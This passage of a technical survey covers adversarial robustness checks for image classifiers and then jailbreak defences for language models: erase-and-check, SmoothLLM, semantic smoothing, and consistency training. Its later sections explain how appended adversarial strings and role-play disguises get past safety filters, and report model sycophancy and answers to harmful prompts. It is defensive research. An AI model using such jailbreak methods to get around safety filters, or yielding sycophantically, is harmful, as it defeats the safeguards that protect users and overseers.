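CPR's measured gain on SVHN depended heavily on the choice of attack. The adversarially trained base model alone had 45.1% robust accuracy. With CPR, accuracy was 64.2% against AutoAttack, an apparent gain of 19.1 points, but 56.7% against the strongest single adaptive attack. When Chen and colleagues counted an image as a failure if any of their attacks succeeded, accuracy was 55.8%, a gain of 10.7 points. On CIFAR-10 the gain shrank less, from 13.1 points to 9.1.

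Most of that drop came from looking for confident errors. An attack that looked for a confident wrong answer and ignored the defender's search reduced accuracy on SVHN to 57.5%. Accounting for the search lowered accuracy by only another 0.8 points on SVHN and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. This may be because a confident error usually has neighbours in the same class, so accounting for the search could add little. But Chen and colleagues also had to approximate the gradient through the search, and a poor approximation would have produced the same small difference. A strong attack that used only the system's final answers would help settle which explanation is right.

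### Claims that implied a breakthrough

Tramèr used his reduction from detectors to classifiers to judge published results without running new attacks on the detectors. He compared the claimed robustness of 14 detectors with that of the most robust classifiers he knew of at half the distance. The detector's claimed robustness was higher in 12 cases.

Few of the detector papers reported robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr often had to derive a lower bound. He added the percentages of clean images misclassified, clean images wrongly rejected and attacks missed, then subtracted the total from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which gives a lower bound of 56% at an ℓ2 distance of 4.0. The best classifier at 2.0 reached 10%. The sum may count the same image more than once, so the detector's claimed robust accuracy could be above 56%.

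These are his figures for three detectors that rely on noise or transformed images:

| Detector | Dataset and norm | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

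Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested only fixed attacks and then concluded that the detector was robust in general. Others tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Detectors also lacked a long-standing baseline like adversarial training, which made implausible figures for robust classifiers easy to spot.

The detectors' claims could also be true, which would mean a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr grants that his argument can't rule this out, but he thinks such a claim should then face the scrutiny that a breakthrough normally gets. Later classifiers still fall short of the most extreme claims. One detector's results implied at least 81% accuracy at 10/255 on CIFAR-10, while the best of the 98 models in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28% at the smaller distance of 8/255.

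Later re-evaluations found weaknesses in all three kinds of detector in the table. Feature squeezing relies on smoothing and coarser colours, and Tramèr cites a 2017 study as showing that simple techniques such as denoising and compression are ineffective. A later attack exposed flaws in Roth and colleagues' noise test. Tramèr also credits two studies with completely breaking many of the surveyed detectors. One of these, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, targeted Yu and colleagues' detector, among others.

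Roth and colleagues' detector was one of only two whose claims stayed below the best classifier, so passing Tramèr's comparison doesn't prove that a claim is right. Some failures are also weaker evidence than others, since Yu and colleagues exceeded the limit by only two points. CPR passes easily, because its 56.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with the same accuracy at 4/255. Palumbo and colleagues trained a network of the same type, ResNet-20, that reached 56.4% at 4/255 without any check.

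### When the picture changes and the prediction does not

The failures described so far are sensitivity failures, in which the prediction changes although the true class does not. A model can also have an invariance failure, in which an attacker or an ordinary change in the scene turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another and the model keeps predicting the old class. A consistency check detects only sensitivity, so too much invariance makes an image more likely to pass.

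In an extreme demonstration, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) used a network that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining internal values of another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on an ordinary network. The researchers set no limit on how much the image could change.

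"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes stable but wrong predictions to the standard training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the right label. A few highly predictive features are often enough for that, and the loss doesn't encourage the model to use the rest. The paper adds a second classifier, trained to predict the class from the internal values that the main classifier ignores. The network is penalised whenever the second classifier succeeds, which pushes information about the class into the scores that the main classifier uses.

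Robust training can make a model more likely to ignore changes that alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the simplest example, a model that predicts the same class for every input. This model is perfectly robust to perturbations, but its prediction also stays the same when the content changes. A less trivial example is an MNIST classifier that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the digit. This removes most small changes, so the model is very robust under the ℓ∞ norm. But it also removes faint strokes, so two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical.

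### What people saw in altered digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the problem by asking 40 people to read altered MNIST digits. An automated method moved each digit towards a similar-looking example of another class, within an ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of readers agreed on a new digit:

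| Limit on the change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Among the digits that people read differently after a perturbation of at most 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new reading on 33%, and an adversarially trained network on none. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. These percentages come from small numbers of images, but every robust model tested did worse than the undefended one. Models trained for larger budgets generally did worse than those trained for smaller ones, and the effect began at budgets below 0.1.

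One of the models had a certificate proving that its predictions for 87% of the MNIST test images were correct under any change of up to 0.4, assuming the change didn't alter the true class. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human readers on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is mathematically valid, but some changes within 0.4 do alter the true class.

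A consistency check would accept many of these errors. Suppose the certificate covers a clean 3, and someone changes the image by 0.3 so that people read it as a 5. Every neighbour within 0.1 of the altered image is at most 0.4 from the original, so the model must label all of them 3. CPR uses a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, so even a perfect search would find no disagreement.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault, because the test set contains few images of this kind. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost black and white, so a model can do well using features that have little to do with reading digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and remains so after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues show on an artificial task that a model using only such a feature can have high accuracy and high measured robustness.

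They found that training on slightly rotated and shifted digits as well as perturbed ones partly solved the problem, because it makes misleading features less reliable. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

### Why the radius must stay below half the distance between classes

Take an image x_A of class A and an image x_B of class B at a distance D from each other, and let z be the point halfway between them. If the radius is at least D/2, then

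$$\lVert x_A-z\rVert=\lVert x_B-z\rVert=\frac{D}{2}\le\rho$$

An ideal check returns A for x_A only if the model predicts A at z, and returns B for x_B only if the model predicts B at z. The model can't predict both labels at z, so the system must reject or misclassify at least one of two valid images. Getting both right requires ρ < D/2.

A radius of D or more is even worse. Each image is then a neighbour of the other, so the check rejects both if the model classifies them correctly. It can accept x_A only if the model is wrong about x_B, and therefore rewards the same excessive invariance seen in the altered digits.

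A classifier can in principle reach the limit of D/2. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) shows that a nearest-neighbour classifier, like the one in Yang and colleagues' proof, is stable up to that limit around every training example.

In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance Yang and colleagues found between training images of different classes is 0.212, which would allow a radius of up to half that, 0.106 or about 27/255. In SVHN, the smallest distance is 0.094, which would allow about 12/255. CPR's radius of 1.4/255 is far below both limits. But these distances are between photographs in the dataset, and a smaller alteration can change a photograph's class. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, so the radius for those images would have to stay below 12.5/255. On ImageNet, a patterned change of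 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which lowers the limit to 8/255.

On MNIST the margin for error is smaller. People read some digits as different ones after a change of 0.3, so the radius should be below 0.15. CPR's radius of 0.1 is below this limit, but the largest radius that Chen and colleagues considered, 0.2, is not.

The attack budget also needs a limit, because no system should have to keep its answer when the right answer has changed. Tramèr points to an MNIST detector tested at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9, far more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could replace many digits with genuine images of a different digit, and no detector could tell that they had been replaced.

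A single radius can't suit every direction. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird clearly recognisable. A classifier should respond to the first change and ignore the second, but both have the same norm. A distance that always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this problem. However, anyone who had such a distance could classify every image by comparing it with one example of each class, so finding the distance is as hard as classifying the images.

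The usual answer to this criticism is that norms are a convenient test and nobody claims they capture meaning. In their 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues accept that norm-based robustness is a useful benchmark, but they object to treating it as sufficient, since a model can make another kind of mistake within the same distance.

### Errors without an attacker

A base model may be stably wrong about an unaltered image. On clean CIFAR-10 images, CPR caught only about a third of the errors that either of its base models made. For the rest, the search found no other class within 1.4/255 of the image.

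When a prediction is stable but wrong, the image may show an unusual dog that the model has learned to call a cat, or it may have the wrong label in the dataset. The model gives the same answer for the perturbed neighbours, so the check gives no reason to doubt it. A larger radius would catch some of these errors, but it would also flag more correct predictions. Comparing the prediction with that of a model trained on different data might help more, if that model did not make the same mistakes.

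### Patches and rotations

A small sticker on a traffic sign changes few pixels but may change them completely. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers about 2% of the area. It can move each of its 75 colour values across the full range from 0 to 1, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 length of the change can reach √75, about 8.7, against a usual budget of 0.5. Such a patch can carry an image far past the boundary, and then neither the size of the base model's margins nor a radius of 1.4/255 gives any assurance that the check will reject the image.

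Rotation has a similar effect. When a white digit on a black background turns by a few degrees, many pixels along its edges switch from black to white or from white to black. People hardly notice the change, but the ℓ∞ distance between the two images is close to its maximum.

Training a model to be robust under one norm doesn't make it robust to other small perturbations, and may make it less so. Tramèr and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 that link robustness under a norm with lower robustness to other small perturbations. In their own MNIST experiments, increasing the ℓ∞ radius made it harder to train a model that could also withstand small rotations and shifts.

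The remedy is to train and check for the changes an attacker can make. Researchers have built defences for patches, some of them with certificates, although Tramèr's theorems don't cover them. For rotations, a defender can compare the prediction on an image with those on rotated copies, as Kalita and Singh do with one slight rotation. A check that searched over all small rotations would have a radius in degrees, which the distance between classes would also limit. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so the radius would have to stay below half that distance, or 90 degrees.

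## What becomes of the radius when the input is text?

A defender can change an image's pixel values by tiny amounts, but can change text only by whole characters or words, and one such change may alter the meaning. Checks for language models therefore measure the radius in edits instead of as a distance between lists of numbers. Most of these checks defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

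### Counting edits

The simplest measure is Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ, so "cat" and "cot" are one apart. Another is the number of substituted words, often allowing only synonyms from a fixed list. A third is the number of added or removed tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Paraphrase has no agreed measure, because two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word, or differ by one word and mean opposite things.

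A limit on the attacker's edits is also harder to justify for text than for images. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that someone who wants a harmful answer has no reason to hide the changes. The text an attacker adds can be longer than the request.

Searching text is also harder, because a gradient search like CPR's has no small steps to take. A 168-character prompt with 100 possible characters at each position has 16,632 neighbours that differ in one character and about 137 million that differ in two.

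### Why the halfway argument weakens

The halfway argument still works for Hamming distance if the distances are whole numbers. Suppose a base model classifies a text correctly after up to r character changes, and an ideal check examines every text within ρ changes of its input. An attacker who makes r + ρ changes cannot get a wrong class accepted, because some text lies r changes from the original and ρ from the attacked version. The base model classifies that text correctly, so the check finds a disagreement and rejects the input. The check must also accept the original text, and it does if ρ is no larger than r.

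For a budget of ten changes, r = 5 and ρ = 5 are enough, so the base model has to withstand only half the budget. For a budget of three, it has to withstand two changes, because a text can't have half a change. For a budget of one, the check doesn't help, because the base model still has to withstand that one change.

The more serious problem is that changing one character can reverse a sentence's meaning, as in "The door is now locked" and "The door is not locked". The radius must stay below half the distance between classes, so here it must be zero. With a radius of one, the check would reject both sentences whenever the model classified both correctly.

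### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only one kind of edit and one kind of error. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. In its simplest form, it defends against an attacker who appends text to a harmful request:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
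3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

Let F(P) be 1 if the filter flags prompt P and 0 otherwise, and let C(P) be the same for erase-and-check. If an attacker appends a string a of at most d tokens, then

$$C(P+a)\ge F(P)$$

One of the shortened versions is exactly P, the request before the attack. If the filter flags P, erase-and-check must flag P + a, whatever a contains. So for a set of harmful prompts, the detection rate under attack is at least the filter's detection rate on the plain prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured the rate on plain prompts using AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test prompts.

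The guarantee covers attacks up to the defender's limit, d. Erase-and-check can use such a large radius, unlike an image check, because it looks only for a change of verdict from safe to harmful, and deleting the end of a safe prompt seldom makes it look harmful.

Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee for safe prompts, because users have little reason to make their own requests look harmful. That reasoning is weaker if an outsider can add text to someone else's prompt, for example through a document the model reads.

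### How the cost and the false alarms grow

With d = 20, erase-and-check needs at most 21 filter calls per prompt. The number rises steeply if the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. These are the counts for a received prompt of 100 tokens:

| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, separately | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

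For separately placed tokens, even the fast DistilBERT filter took 28 seconds per prompt at d = 6.

Increasing d can add false alarms but not remove them, because the filter still checks every version it checked at the smaller d, plus some new ones. If each version of a safe prompt had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the filter would flag 2% of safe prompts after 21 checks and 84% after 1,811. Shortening can also make a harmless sentence look more harmful. For example, removing the last four words of "How do I kill time at an airport?" leaves "How do I kill".

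The measured rates are much lower than they would be if the filter's errors were independent, presumably because the versions are so similar that the filter tends to classify them the same way. When deleting from the end, erase-and-check passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, for every d up to 30. When deleting blocks anywhere, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to d = 12. DistilBERT still passed 118 of 120 safe prompts (98.3%) at d = 30. Kumar and colleagues had trained it on shortened safe prompts, so it had learned to classify odd fragments as usually harmless.

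A defender can also give up the guarantee to save time. The filter alone detected none of the harmful prompts when an automated attack added 20-token strings optimised to fool DistilBERT. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions raised detection above 90%. Another variant repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harmfulness score, much as CPR searches for its worst-case neighbour. After nine deletions, it detected over 94% of the harmful prompts and flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones.

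### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. The defence makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes q percent of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a separate judge decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. The defence then returns an answer that matches the majority verdict, counting a tie as safe.

Random changes work better on text than on images because some automated attacks append strings that usually stop working when a tenth of their characters are changed. Robey and colleagues assume that such a string is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if and only if at least k of the string's characters have changed.

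If p is the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack, the probability that the vote does so is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}p^t(1-p)^{N-t}$$

Suppose k is 5 and the prompt has 168 characters, 96 of them in the attacker's string, which are typical lengths in the SmoothLLM experiments. At q = 5%, SmoothLLM replaces eight characters per copy, and a single copy defeats the attack about half the time. A vote of ten copies defeats it about two times in three. At q = 10%, SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters, a single copy succeeds about 99% of the time, and the vote almost never fails. Adding copies helps only if a single copy succeeds more than half the time. If a single copy succeeds 40% of the time, a vote of ten succeeds only 37% of the time.

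In the experiments, the appended strings succeeded on 98% of prompts against Vicuna and 52% against Llama 2, both open models from 2023. With two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the success rate fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% for both models.

The same noise makes ordinary questions harder to read. These are Llama 2's scores on two multiple-choice tests, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), with 20 copies and random replacements:

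| Characters replaced | PIQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 33.8% |
| 2% | 69.2% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 64.3% | 24.8% |

PIQA offers two choices per question and OpenBookQA four, so guessing would score 50% and 25%. At a 5% replacement rate, the model loses almost half of its lead over guessing on PIQA and all of it on OpenBookQA. Replacing a single block of adjacent characters at the same rate does less damage, and the model scores 70.3% on PIQA.

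Too much noise can also distort the measurement. At q = 20%, the model often replied that the prompt made no sense. The judge found no standard refusal phrases in these replies and counted them as jailbreaks. With few copies, the measured attack success could therefore rise with q.

Robey and colleagues report that a variant preserves ordinary performance by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As they describe it, however, if the alterations defeated an attack, the vote would find no jailbreak and the model would answer the attacked prompt in its original form. That is hard to reconcile with the low attack success they report for the variant.

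### Replacing noise with paraphrase

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character noise can change ordinary requests so much that the model no longer understands them. Its defence instead makes the copies by rewriting the prompt in ways meant to keep its meaning, such as paraphrasing, summarising or translating. This should preserve more of the model's usefulness, but the defence no longer has a radius. The defender can choose the number and type of rewrites but cannot say how far they are from the original prompt.

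*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) keeps the disruption but adds a second stage to repair the text. In one comparison on GPT-3.5-Turbo, attacks succeeded 31% of the time against this method and 38% against semantic smoothing. GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### Run-time checks on 2026 models

Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM both assume that the attack is an addition that can be deleted or damaged. Many jailbreaks are fluent requests presented as fiction or role-play. Deleting the last few words does not recover a plain request, and a few misspellings do not change what the user is asking for.

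Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested 100 such prompts on six open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The figures are averages over the six models:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% |

Differences this small could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more than the defence. Without any defence, four models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56.

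The results for erase-and-check fit the explanation that there was nothing to delete. Pratap and colleagues removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt, and the attack success rate was the same at all three limits. For every prompt, the filter classified all the shortened versions the same way.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe. Attack success on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, which could have caused the increase because it has the model answer altered prompts. Attack success on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, but erase-and-check, as Kumar and colleagues define it, can only block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so it cannot cause a jailbreak. Variation between runs or in the scoring more likely explains that rise, and could also explain part of the increase on Phi-4.

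### Training for agreement

A defender can also train the model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this. Both pair a plain request with the same request inside a jailbreak.

In output training, Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned the model to give the disguised prompt the same answer it had given the plain prompt. They kept only pairs where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. In activation training, they trained the model so that its internal values on the disguised prompt matched those on the plain prompt, over the ending that the two prompts share.

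Unlike TRADES, which searches for the worst perturbation within a budget, consistency training uses disguises that people have designed, so it has no radius and no guarantee for a disguise outside the training set. The tests below mixed familiar and new disguises. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
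|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Output training stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also refused a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts it had previously answered. Those prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, so the loss on ordinary requests should be smaller. The sets are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, output training caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts. ClearHarm attack success fell from 76.4% to 11.0%, while the share of prompts answered fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak and stayed at 93.0% on XSTest.

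Irpan and colleagues used the same methods against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They added a wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model resisted it. Output training raised this rate from 67.8% to 79.5% on Gemma 3 27B, and from 86.0% to 89.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy on the unaltered questions changed by about one percentage point.

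Consistency training compares answers during training rather than at run time, so the trained model gives one answer to each prompt, while SmoothLLM needs N. The trainer also has both the original and the disguised prompt, whereas a run-time check starts with only the disguised one and requires a search for a revealing neighbour. But since no answers are compared at run time, there is no warning when a new disguise changes the trained model's response.

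### Later work on consistency training

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on fixed answers teaches a model to memorise their wording. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the disguised prompt during training. A frozen copy that sees the plain prompt then scores each token of the answer by how likely the copy would have been to produce that token. Across three models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points, while the new method largely avoided such losses.

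Han and colleagues note that defences that stop fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. However, SmoothLLM and on-policy training held up in adaptive tests run by their own designers.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods by what changes in the prompt, which part of the model must stay the same, and how the trainer measures disagreement. Which part must stay the same can determine whether the training helps. The researchers tested Gemma 3 27B in long conversations where the user kept rejecting its answers, which can lead it to write replies that resemble distress. Training the outputs to stay the same nearly eliminated these replies, but three methods that matched internal values made them more common.

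Like a run-time check, consistency training can preserve a wrong answer. If the model already responds badly to the plain prompt, the training teaches it to respond just as badly to the disguised one. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by discarding pairs where the model answered the plain harmful request. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani, which found that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misaligned behaviour.
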